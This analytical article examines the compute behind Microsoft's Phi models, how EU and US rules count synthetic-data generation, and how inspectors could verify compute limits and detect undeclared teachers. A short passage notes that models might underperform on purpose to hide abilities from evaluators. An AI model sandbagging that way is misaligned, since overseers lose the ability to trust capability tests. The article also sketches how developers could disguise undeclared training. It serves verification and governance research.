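Llama 3.3 70B used about 7.5 times as much training compute as phi-4, but counting the compute used to generate phi-4's synthetic data could remove much of phi-4's advantage. If generation took as much compute as phi-4's own training, the ratio would fall below 4. With a 300-billion-parameter teacher and a k of 10, it would fall to about 2, and in the table's highest-compute case phi-4 would have taken more compute than Llama 3.3. A full comparison would also count the compute used to generate Llama 3.3's data,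 which would raise the ratio.

Generating the reasoning data for Phi-4-reasoning may have taken much more compute than training on it. The teacher, OpenAI's o3-mini, wrote 8.3 billion tokens of reasoning, which would take 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP if it has 100 billion active parameters and 1.7 × 10²² FLOP if it has a trillion. Microsoft's training on those tokens took about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Generating the data and training on it both took little compute compared with what had already been used to train phi-4.

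### Dividing the cost of training the teacher

GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model from which OpenAI developed GPT-3.5, processed about 300 billion tokens in training. This took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 800 times phi-1's compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 24 times phi-4's compute. Erben and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 processors, and they say that training runs for leading models usually last two to four months at 20% to 60% of peak speed. Those figures give a range of 0.8 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so Epoch AI's estimate is plausible.

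Counting all of GPT-4's training compute toward each student model makes little sense. If a thousand small models trained on GPT-4's output, the same compute would be counted a thousand times. Counting none of it is defensible, because OpenAI would have trained GPT-4 whether or not Microsoft wanted synthetic textbooks.

A compromise is to charge each student in proportion to its use. If T is the teacher's training compute and D_all the number of tokens the teacher processes over its whole life, the student's share is

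A = T · k · D_S / D_all

Each token's share of the training compute is then T / D_all, in addition to the 2 · N_T needed to generate it. The two are equal when D_all = T / (2 · N_T), which is 40 trillion tokens if GPT-4 has 250 billion active parameters. If the teacher processes 40 trillion tokens over its life, including its training compute doubles the compute counted for generating the student's data. If it processes 400 trillion, the increase is only a tenth. For a popular commercial model, generation may therefore account for nearly all of the compute behind each token.

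But if a laboratory trains a large model, never releases it and uses it only to teach a smaller one, D_all is little more than the training set, and nearly all of T is attributed to the student.

Proportional charging does not answer every question about teachers. An estimate of how much compute a developer needs today, when good teachers are for sale, can ignore T. But an estimate of how much compute the world needed before a 14-billion-parameter model could reach phi-4's scores should probably include one full GPT-4-class training run, unless the same recipe would have worked with a weaker teacher. Erben and colleagues doubt that anyone can do better than such rough answers, because researchers can't measure how a teacher's training compute turns into better data, and even a measured improvement in the student can't be converted into FLOP.

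### Whether phi-4 inherited its abilities

The teacher's training matters more if the student mainly copies the teacher's abilities. Abdin and colleagues describe the earlier Phi models as largely distilled from GPT-4, but they don't describe phi-4 this way, because it beats its teacher, GPT-4o, on GPQA and MATH. Their description doesn't quite fit phi-1, since GPT-3.5 wrote its synthetic text and GPT-4 only rated code files.

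Phi-1 had already beaten its teacher on HumanEval. If it still counts as largely distilled, then beating the teacher on a test does not by itself show that a model goes beyond distillation.

A student can also surpass its teacher while learning only from the teacher's output. Suppose GPT-4o answers a certain kind of question correctly in 60% of attempts. If it answers each question nine times and Microsoft keeps the most common answer, that answer is right at least 73% of the time. A student that learned all of these answers would beat its teacher by at least 13 points on such questions. Checking the answers helps even more. If the teacher solves a hard problem in 30% of attempts, eight attempts have a 94% chance of including at least one correct solution, and a developer who can recognise it can train the student on that solution alone. Phi-4's developers used both methods.

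These gains come from repeated attempts, each of which uses generation compute. With nine answers per question, k is at least 9 for that part of the data. So if voting and selection lifted phi-4 above GPT-4o, they also increased the generation compute that phi-4's training compute excludes. The gains still depend on the teacher, because voting and checking can only select from solutions the teacher writes.

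But some of phi-4's training did not come from GPT-4o. People wrote many of the questions. Pivotal token search, which put phi-4 ahead of GPT-4o on GPQA, relied on phi-4's own attempts and checked answers, so Microsoft's claim is reasonable for that step.

Across all tests, Phi-4 looks more like a student model with a few strengths. It beats GPT-4o on two of the 13 tests in the report and trails it on the other 11, by 0.2 points on ArenaHard and by 10 on LiveBench. Both wins are in subjects where answers are easy to check, so Microsoft could select and vote most effectively there.

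A cleaner test would repeat the recipe with a weaker teacher and measure how much the student's scores drop. Microsoft has not published such a test for phi-4, but Phi-4-reasoning improved when its teacher, o3-mini, used more reasoning effort, which suggests that the teacher still mattered. Phi-4 beat GPT-4o on two benchmarks, which shows that it is more than a copy of GPT-4o, but not that Microsoft could have built it without a model of that class.

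### What the EU counts

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of "general-purpose" models to, among other things, document the model, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. If a model has "systemic risk", its developer must also evaluate it, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The law presumes systemic risk when a model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A recital, one of the explanatory notes that precede the law's articles, lists "synthetic data generation" among the activities that count towards this total.

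The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, approved on 18 July 2025, give two definitions of training compute. For ordinary general-purpose models, the Commission counts only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters. To decide whether a model has systemic risk, it counts, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, and it has had the power to fine since August 2026.

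Only the second count includes generation compute. If the synthetic data is not publicly accessible, the developer must count the compute that the teacher used to generate it, including the compute for discarded samples. In the Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. The count therefore covers all of k in the notation above.

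Several related costs stay out:

- the compute that generated publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be indistinguishable from other public data
- failed experiments in synthetic data generation, if the developer throws the results away
- the training of "parent" models used in distillation
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the ones that score answers in reinforcement learning

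For phi-4, this means that GPT-4o's drafts and criticisms would count but its training would not. How far phi-4 inherited its abilities therefore makes no difference in European law. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a legal commentary from Technology's Legal Edge, concludes that the original model's compute does count towards whether a distilled version is a general-purpose model. That conclusion fits a quantised version, which keeps the original's parameters in compressed form. It is hard to reconcile with how the guidelines' annex treats distillation, since a distilled student usually has its own parameters.

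Under the exemption for public data, two developers could train identical models on identical text, and only the one who kept the text private would have to count the compute used to generate it. Developers who train on Cosmopedia or SYNTH, two open synthetic datasets, don't have to count any compute for generating that data. But the exemption also gives developers near the threshold a reason to publish their data, since doing so can lower their count. Outsiders could then search the data for test questions.

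Developers may also struggle to estimate the compute behind a teacher's output. The European Commission accepts any method that the developer, in its best judgement, considers accurate to within 30%. But the calculation requires the number of parameters the teacher uses for each token, which a developer buying text from a commercial model usually doesn't know. Outside guesses for GPT-4o can easily differ by a factor of ten. Microsoft may know more than most developers because it hosts OpenAI's models.

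### The Phi models against the two thresholds

The law sets the 10²⁵ threshold. The Commission added an indicative threshold of 10²³ FLOP for general-purpose models, which applies to models that can generate text, speech, images or video. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the Commission first proposed 10²² and raised it after a public consultation. Phi-2, at 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, is above the proposed threshold but well below the final one.

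The table compares the Phi models with both thresholds. The last column includes generation compute where it can be estimated. The estimates use 175 billion parameters for the teachers of phi-1 and phi-1.5, and the range in the earlier table for phi-4's teacher.

| Model | Own training compute (FLOP) | Against 10²³ (own compute only) | Share of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1 | 3.9 × 10²⁰ | 260 times below | less than 0.01% |
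| phi-1.5 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 85 times below | 0.08% |
| phi-2 | 2.3 × 10²² | 4 times below | at least 0.2% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 7.5 × 10²² | slightly below | at least 0.8% |
| phi-3-medium | 4.0 × 10²³ | 4 times above | at least 4% |
| phi-4 | 8.4 × 10²³ | 8 times above | 9% to 88% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B | 8.6 × 10²³, including phi-4 | 9 times above | 9% to 89% |

Most of these models came out before August 2025, when the duties began, so the table shows where such models would fall rather than what Microsoft had to do.

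No Phi model reaches the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, even with generous assumptions. Phi-4 would reach it only if its teacher used a trillion parameters per token and processed more than 11 tokens for each one Microsoft kept. Generation compute is more likely to push larger models past the threshold. Llama 3.3 70B probably took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A developer with a training run of that size would pass the threshold if a trillion-parameter teacher also processed about 1.9 trillion tokens of private data.

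The European Commission justified its lower compute threshold, 10²³ FLOP, with estimates for eight unnamed models of around a billion parameters. Model A, the one with the least compute, has 3.8 billion parameters and processed 3.3 trillion tokens. Microsoft has published the same figures for Phi-3 Mini, so Model A is very probably that model. Its estimated compute is 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the threshold.

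If generation compute counted toward the 10²³ threshold, Phi-3 Mini could easily cross it. About 70 billion synthetic tokens from a 175-billion-parameter teacher would be enough, even at k = 1. Under the actual rule, the Commission can still, in exceptional cases, treat a model below the threshold as general-purpose if it shows significant generality and competently performs a wide range of tasks. A small model that scores like a much larger one is an obvious candidate for this exception.

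Crossing 10²³ would also make it easier for outsiders to identify the teacher model. Mondaq's *European Commission releases mandatory template for public disclosure of AI training data* explains that developers of general-purpose models must state whether they trained on synthetic data from other AI models and, if so, name those models and describe their training origins. Readers could then try to make an estimate like the one above for phi-1.

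### Microsoft's objection

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a three-page paper with no named author, asked the Commission to drop the duty to track generation compute before it settled its guidelines. The German parliament's lobbying register lists the paper as a statement by Microsoft Deutschland GmbH, Microsoft's German subsidiary (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2025). Microsoft sent it to the German economics ministry on 23 June 2025, a week before the Commission presented an earlier version of the guidelines to the member states.

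Microsoft argues that developers rarely train on all the synthetic text they generate, so the compute used to produce it has no direct connection to the data in the final mixture. It also argues that when only part of a dataset is synthetic, isolating the compute behind that part is "technically infeasible".

The Commission's rule counts the compute for all the generated samples, used or not, so a developer doesn't have to work out which tokens were kept. The guidelines' annex has no rule for dividing that compute when several models train on the same private text, as phi-1 and phi-1.5 did.

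Microsoft's claim that counting the teacher's compute is infeasible is too strong for a model like phi-4. Abdin and colleagues published the number of unique tokens in each part of its training mixture, and a developer that calls a commercial model pays by the token, so it also has records of the drafts. Microsoft's argument is stronger for mixed or bought datasets, which may lack records of which model wrote which passage. Web pages that people wrote with a chatbot are even harder to account for, but the exemption for public data covers them.

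Microsoft also made the Phi papers' argument to regulators, writing in the paper that "data quality, not volume, is what drives model risk or performance". The company accepted training compute as the most practical proxy for now, but asked for an optional alternative test based on capabilities and for the 10²⁵ threshold to be raised to 10²⁶. If data quality matters that much, however, there is a good case for counting the compute used to improve the data, because leaving it out would miss part of what makes the model capable.

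### What the Commission's outside experts advised

Erben and colleagues also recommended leaving generation compute out, for different reasons. They would count a computation if it updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which learned by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and training on it only about 10¹¹, so counting the training alone would miss over 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues count the compute used to choose the moves because the moves depended on the program's current state and would be of little use to another model.

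Most of Phi's synthetic data fails this test, because a textbook that GPT-3.5 wrote for phi-1 can also be used to train any other model. Erben and colleagues compare generating such data to building a dataset, which happens before and apart from training. The pivotal-token data for phi-4 would probably count, since Microsoft made it by running phi-4 from many points in a solution. The o3-mini traces for Phi-4-reasoning would not count, although Microsoft chose the prompts partly by what phi-4 could and could not do.

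They also give practical reasons. An auditor can't reliably tell which model wrote a passage, and one public preference dataset, UltraFeedback, drew on 17 models, many of them closed. The compute behind a training example also varies with how many drafts the developer rejects. Finally, they don't want developers that generate text themselves to have a higher compute count than developers that buy it. The Commission's rule treats those two groups alike as long as the text is private, but it treats private and public text differently.

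Whether data can be reused is a sensible test for dividing compute among models, but a poor one for judging what a model can do. Phi-1.5's synthetic text could be used to train any model, yet leaving it out of the count would probably omit about six-sevenths of the compute behind phi-1.5. It would also let a developer lower its count by shifting compute from training to data generation. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that every definition encourages this kind of avoidance, and that the AI Act's recital lists synthetic data generation as compute to count. The Commission followed the recital on generation and its advisers on the teacher's training.

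Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of the total. Under that rule, Microsoft could skip detailed tracking of generation for phi-4 if the teacher used 100 billion parameters and k was below about 2.6. With a larger teacher or more drafts, generation could exceed the 20% limit.

### American rules

The United States set a higher threshold in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The order did not specify whether the compute used to generate synthetic data counted. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

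California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, kept the 10²⁶ threshold. The count includes compute for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes to an existing model. The act doesn't mention synthetic data or teachers. On a plain reading, the compute GPT-4o used to write tokens for phi-4 would not count, because it was not part of a training run. Each Phi model's own training used less than a hundredth of the threshold, so the omission would matter only for much larger models.

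New York's legislature took the teacher into account more directly. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, as well as smaller models distilled from them at a compute cost above $5 million. Its definition of distillation included training on a larger model's output, which would describe most of the Phi series. New York later amended the act to bring it closer to California's law, so the distillation clause may not take effect in that form.

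The Phi models would probably not have been covered even under the 2025 wording. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a fifth of the threshold, so its students would not have counted as distilled from a covered model. Phi-4 also fell below the $5 million cost minimum. Erben and colleagues cite a price of roughly $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts phi-4's training run at about $600,000. Small models that learn from large ones can cost so little to train that this minimum would exempt most of them, however capable the teacher.

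## What could an inspector conclude from a model that scores too well for its declared compute?

Suppose several countries agree to limit the compute used to train any one model. An inspector receives a model's weights (the values of its parameters), its test scores and the developer's figure for its training compute. If the scores match those of models trained with ten times as much compute, the inspector has good reason to ask for records but little reason to accuse the developer. Better data, training on a stronger model's output, or test questions leaked into the training data could each produce the same high scores as undeclared training, and testing the model can rule out only some of these explanations.

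### Capability as evidence in verification proposals

Most proposals for checking such an agreement start from computer chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs and data centres, some of which don't require the suspected country to grant access. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One such scheme requires special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides trust.

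Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, come closer to using capability itself, suggesting that countries may want to test each other's models to confirm that capabilities are growing slowly. The testers would need to be sure that they had the right model, that the process was secure for both sides and that the tests measured what they were meant to. Scher and Thiergart also list algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification. Better training data causes the same difficulty, because a compute limit restrains capability only while the capability gained per FLOP is predictable.

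Low scores are even weaker evidence than high ones. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that developers or models might underperform on purpose, that developers can lock abilities behind a password, and that nobody knows how to establish an upper bound on a model's abilities. A developer that understates its compute could therefore avoid a suspiciously high score by submitting a model that hides its abilities.

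Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, find that a model's ability tracks the cost of developing it but is harder for outsiders to verify than compute. They would use compute as a first filter, then test the abilities of models above the threshold. An inspector who starts from a surprising score works in the opposite direction and needs a procedure for following up. An article in War on the Rocks describes one for a treaty on chip use, in which a joint secretariat compares records of chip use with inventories and requests managed access when the evidence suggests a violation. A high score could reasonably trigger such a request. The parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach, and a score alone would be a poor criterion.

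### Four explanations and what each predicts

An inspector who has the weights can count the parameters, N, so if C ≈ 6ND gives too low a figure for a dense model's training compute, C, the developer must have understated the number of tokens, D. The other way to cheat is to secretly train a larger model, use its output to teach the small one, and accurately declare only the small model's training run.

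The table sets out what each explanation predicts and what earlier evidence shows for Phi.

| Check | Better data | A stronger teacher's output | Leaked tests | Undeclared larger run | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh tests | Score holds | Score holds | Score drops | Score holds | About 3 points lost on new arithmetic problems; phi-1's lead over StarCoder vanished on 50 new coding problems |
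| Factual recall | Average for its size, lower if the data lacks web text | The same | Average, unless the recall test leaked | Average or slightly higher | phi-4 average on obscure facts, low on SimpleQA |
| Reworded questions | Small drop, larger if the data has a uniform style | The same | Large drop if the leak was word for word | Small drop | phi-1 and Phi-3 Mini sensitive to wording and layout |
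| Resemblance to a teacher's output | None | Strong | None | None, unless a hidden model wrote the data | No published test |
| Records | Filters, data mixture, ablations | Generated text, bills, the teacher's name | Test questions in the data | Unexplained chip use | Token counts and main teachers published, data withheld |

Testing the model on new questions can reveal whether benchmark questions leaked into its training data, but it cannot distinguish between the other three explanations, because all of them give the model real ability. Rewording the benchmark questions is a weaker test for leaks than it seems, because uniform training data also makes a model sensitive to wording.

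Factual recall is mainly a check on a model's size. Li found that it depends on the number of parameters and hardly at all on the release date, although newer models have generally trained on more text. Training on extra tokens may therefore have little effect on recall. The check is useful when the inspector can only use the model through an online service, where the developer might be running a larger model than the one it declared.

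An inspector can learn more from an uneven set of scores. Training on ten times as much ordinary web text should raise a model's scores on most tests. Phi-4 is strong in mathematics and science and weak in following instructions, which fits its training data. But a developer that used undeclared compute on synthetic mathematics problems would get the same pattern.

Better data and a stronger teacher model together explain the published evidence on Phi, with leaked benchmark questions adding a few points. The table cannot separate the effects of data and teacher, because most of Phi's better data came from a teacher. An undeclared training run is not needed to explain any of the results in the table.

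### How far a tenfold anomaly should move the inspector

Bayes' rule gives the size of the update:

odds after = odds before × P(anomaly | undeclared run) / P(anomaly | no undeclared run)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. An anomaly is strong evidence only if honest developers rarely produce one.

In an illustrative example, an inspector examines 1,000 models, and 2% of them had an undeclared larger training run. Half of those 20 score as if they had been trained with ten times their declared compute. If the other 980 were all trained on ordinary data, and 1% of them show the same anomaly through leaks or luck, about 10 correctly declared models also stand out. The anomaly therefore raises the probability of an undeclared run from 2% to about 50%.

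Now suppose that 30% of the honest developers concentrate on data as Microsoft did, and that a fifth of their models show the anomaly.

| Developer | Models | Chance of a tenfold anomaly | Models that show one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared larger run | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Honest, data-centred | 294 | 20% | 59 |
| Honest, ordinary data | 686 | 1% | 7 |

Only 10 of the 76 suspicious models, or 13%, involve cheating. The likelihood ratio has fallen from 50 to about 7.5, which is enough to justify a closer look but not a sanction. If the initial rate of cheating were 10%, the same anomaly would raise the probability to 45%, so the inspector's prior opinion of the developers matters as much as the score.

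The one-in-five chance for data-centred developers is a guess, but a plausible one. Independent groups have cut the compute they needed by a factor of 3 to 10 by improving ordinary web text. Leading laboratories can also use very different amounts of compute to reach similar performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute.

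The size of the anomaly also depends on the comparison model. Phi-1's advantage over other code models ranged from 4-fold to 240-fold, so an inspector who could choose the comparison model could make almost any developer look suspicious. The parties would have to fix the comparison models before anyone saw the scores. They would also have to update them as better data became common, because otherwise every competent developer would eventually appear to be cheating.

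If the 7 anomalies among ordinary developers all came from leaked test questions, a fresh test would rule them out and leave 69 suspicious models. A good result on the fresh test would therefore raise the probability of an undeclared run slightly, to 14.5%.

Repeating the training would help much more. Scher and Thiergart describe how a verifier could re-run part of a declared computation in a data centre that both sides trust. This would be quick for a model with suspiciously low declared compute, since phi-1's entire main training run took four days on eight processors. If the declared recipe reproduces the score for 90% of honest models and 5% of dishonest ones, a failed re-run raises the probability of cheating from 13% to about 59%, and a successful one lowers it to under 1%. The developer would have to hand over its training data, and the re-run would not measure the compute used to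 generate that data.

### Phi as a false alarm and as a cover story

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would be lower than any legal threshold for the most powerful models, but it is convenient for an example. Phi-4's own training took 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, just within that limit. On the six tests where it beats Llama 3.3 70B, it scores like a model that took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An inspector who inferred compute from those six tests would conclude that Microsoft had used about six times the limit.

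Going by all the published evidence, an inspector who accused Microsoft of a secret training run for phi-4 would have been wrong. But an inspector who claimed that more than 10²⁴ FLOP went into the model could have been right. If GPT-4o used 100 billion parameters per token and processed more than two tokens for each one Microsoft kept, generating the synthetic data would by itself have put phi-4 over the limit. Whether the inspector was wrong would then depend on whether the agreement counted the compute GPT-4o used to generate training data, as European law partly does.

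Phi-1's anomaly was much larger but would have mattered less, because multiplying its training compute by 240 gives 9.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is less than a tenth of the example limit. An inspector should do this multiplication before investigating, because many small models could be under the limit even if their developers had lied about compute.

A failed replication would also have been misleading. Cosmo-1b, Hugging Face's open copy of the recipe, used more compute than phi-1.5 but scored lower, and an inspector might have taken this as proof that Microsoft had under-reported its training compute. Weaker synthetic text could explain the lower score just as well, and an outsider without Microsoft's data could not have determined which explanation was right.

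A dishonest developer could exploit the same uncertainty. Suppose it trains a 14-billion-parameter model on 60 trillion tokens, which takes about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but declares only 10 trillion tokens. It attributes the scores to textbook-quality data and cites Phi as precedent. When asked for the data, it refuses for proprietary reasons, which the phi-1 paper also cited. Its paperwork would look the same as an honest developer's.

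Independent research makes synthetic data a less plausible excuse in some subjects. A claimed 50-fold reduction in compute on general-knowledge tests would be far outside the range that other groups have measured. They have not established such a range for mathematics and code, where Phi's gains are largest. A developer hiding compute would do best to have its suspiciously high scores in those subjects, so the inspector should insist most firmly on a re-run there.

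### Identifying a teacher from its student

An inspector who suspects that a model learned from an undeclared teacher can look for similarities between its output and a possible teacher's. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) found that shared word sequences alone are unreliable for identifying a teacher, although students pick up their teachers' preferred grammatical patterns. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) scores each candidate teacher by how closely its output agrees with the student's, but applies this to models that classify or generate images.

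Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, get much better results by also using an earlier version of the student. They collect answers from each candidate teacher to a set of public prompts. They then measure how predictable each answer is for the student and for the earlier version, and calculate

f = ℓ_R − ℓ_S

where ℓ_S is the student's average prediction error per token on the teacher's answer, and ℓ_R is the earlier version's. A high f means that training since the earlier version has made this teacher's writing more predictable. The candidate with the highest average is the likeliest teacher. Comparing with the earlier version matters because some teachers write text that any model finds easy to predict. Without that comparison, the student's probabilities pointed to the wrong teacher for every student of Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-120b.

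Rawat and colleagues trained their own students from combinations of four small models, three teachers and two sets of mathematics prompts, and kept the 19 that improved. The method identified the correct teacher from four candidates each time, even when the test prompts differed from the training prompts. It also identified DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for seven publicly released models known to have learned from it.

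The method can identify a teacher even when the student has had very little exposure to it. In one experiment, it ranked the right teacher first after the student had trained on only 32 examples. Detecting a teacher therefore does not show that the teacher explains the score. In Rawat and colleagues' experiments, training on a thousand examples raised a 1.5-billion-parameter student's score by only 1 to 8 points on a set of 500 MATH problems. An inspector would still have to ask how much of the teacher's output went into the training data.

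Telling whether any of the candidates was a model's teacher is harder than picking the likeliest one. Rawat and colleagues call a model distilled if the gap between the two highest averages exceeds a threshold. A threshold tuned on their own student models was right for 85.5% of those cases but only 53.6% of cases with the public models, barely better than chance. Tuning it on other students of DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy on the public models to 93%. The test also missed six of the seven students of Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out long reasoning. When the team removed the true teacher from the candidates and its students from the tuning data, the test wrongly named another teacher for 5 of 19 models.

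When Rawat and colleagues used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, without its visible reasoning, accuracy on the public models fell to zero. They did not test students with several teachers or data that one model wrote and another rewrote, and they say it is unclear which model the method would identify in the second case.

These limits matter for Phi, which Rawat and colleagues cite as an example of distillation but did not test. Phi-4 was pretrained on a mix of synthetic text and other sources, and its teacher, GPT-4o, is not a reasoning model. Phi-4-reasoning would suit the method better, because phi-4 could serve as the earlier version and the training data consisted mainly of reasoning traces. But its teacher was o3-mini, and OpenAI does not expose the original reasoning of o1. If the same is true of o3-mini, an outside inspector would lack the text the method needs.

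The method also works only when the teacher is among the candidate models. An inspector should worry most about a teacher that the developer trained in secret and never released, and the test could miss it because it would not be a candidate. Access to every model on the developer's own systems would partly solve this, unless the developer had deleted the teacher.

### Accusations of undeclared distillation

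Recent disputes over companies' terms of service and trade policy raise the inspector's question too. American export controls limit Chinese laboratories' access to advanced chips, but those laboratories have still released strong models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that this progress depends in significant part on abilities extracted from American models, and that people are wrong to take it as evidence that innovation can get around the controls. Anthropic sells one of the American models and supports the controls, so it has an interest in this explanation.

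Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Microsoft used 1.4 million prompts to turn phi-4 into Phi-4-reasoning. By those figures, Moonshot and MiniMax had enough material to change a model's abilities considerably, though nobody outside the companies knows how much of it they trained on. Anthropic identified the laboratories from internet addresses, account records and similar data, and did not publish a test of their models.

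In June 2026, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of 28.8 million interactions through nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic-Alibaba dispute puts AI distillation under spotlight*. Alibaba denied wrongdoing, and nobody had independently verified the claim. On 30 September, OpenAI announced that it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked a core group of accounts to people at Moonshot. International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports this along with newer allegations from anonymous sources, and says no one has published server logs, account records or training data. Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation.

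Of these cases, Moonshot's Kimi K3 most resembles a model that scores too well for its declared compute. The White House accused Moonshot of making it by distilling Anthropic's Fable model. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports researchers' reply that there was no evidence for this, and some of them pointed to the model's technical innovations. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) placed the model second only to Fable 5 on a private test of office work. Because the tasks are private, leaked questions are unlikely to explain the result, but it does not help an inspector decide between distillation, better methods and more compute.

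Rawat and colleagues also tried their method on older disputed cases. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, ranked as the most likely teacher of Alibaba's QwQ-32B, released two months later. OpenAI's o1 and an earlier QwQ model ranked near the top among possible teachers of DeepSeek-R1. Both DeepSeek-R1 and o1 used characters outside the basic English set unusually often. Rawat and colleagues call these results preliminary, because the candidate teachers may have learned from one another and real models may have several teachers. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the research.

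An inspector should run the weights instead of testing a public service, because the service may secretly use another company's model. In September 2026, Anthropic claimed that Moonshot had secretly passed Kimi users' questions to Claude and presented the answers as its own, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in one case. China's commerce ministry had earlier said that accusations of industrial-scale distillation had no factual or legal basis. If Anthropic is right, anyone who tested Kimi online during that time may have measured Claude's ability and attributed it to Moonshot's training.

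### What a duty to declare synthetic data would catch

One remedy is to make developers declare how much synthetic data they used, which model wrote it and how much compute that took. For phi-4, this would have replaced the wide range of estimates for generation compute with a single declared figure. The inspector would also know which teacher model to test for. If the declared teacher scores below the student on every benchmark and the developer cannot show that it used voting or checked the answers, the declaration looks incomplete.

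Outside records could confirm some declarations. If the teacher is another company's commercial model, that company knows how many tokens it sold and to which account. Anthropic's and OpenAI's accusations show that providers can sometimes trace traffic even when customers hide their identity. No outside records exist if the developer runs an open-weight teacher on its own chips or built the teacher itself.

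Honest declarations will also be incomplete. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) describes a system that reads a model's official papers, web pages and code to find every model and dataset it depended on, then repeats the search for each of those. Across four unusually well-documented releases, the system found 1,060 dependencies, in chains of up to eight steps. For example, training data for the research model DR Tulu traces back to Claude Sonnet 3.7 through another project. The developers themselves did not know about some of the dependencies, so an omission from a declaration is weak evidence of intent to deceive.

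The same search found that the open model Olmo 3 was trained on data derived from IFEval, an instruction-following test that its developers also used to evaluate it. This overlap could have inflated its score. An inspector could spot such overlaps if a declaration listed datasets and their origins.

Adhikesaven and colleagues count only what developers have disclosed, and warn that a model may appear to have few dependencies because its developer published little. A duty to declare could therefore make the most open developers look the most dependent on others. Teacher detection cannot make up for missing disclosures, because many uses of a model, such as filtering text or judging answers, leave little or no trace in the student's weights. Developers will also resist detailed disclosure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that full declarations of compute use would contain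 a laboratory's weights and algorithms, which are its core intellectual property.

An inspector could not tell from a declaration alone that a developer had trained on more tokens than it admitted, but a re-run might show it. A re-run would not expose a developer that secretly trained a large model and labelled its output as the work of a commercial teacher, because the declared data would reproduce the declared score. To detect that, the inspector would need records of chip use. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, lets others check it, and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. The register would have to cover the months before the student's training as well as the training itself. A teacher like GPT-4 takes about 24 times as much compute to train as phi-4 did, so its chip-hours should be easier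 to find than its traces in the student.
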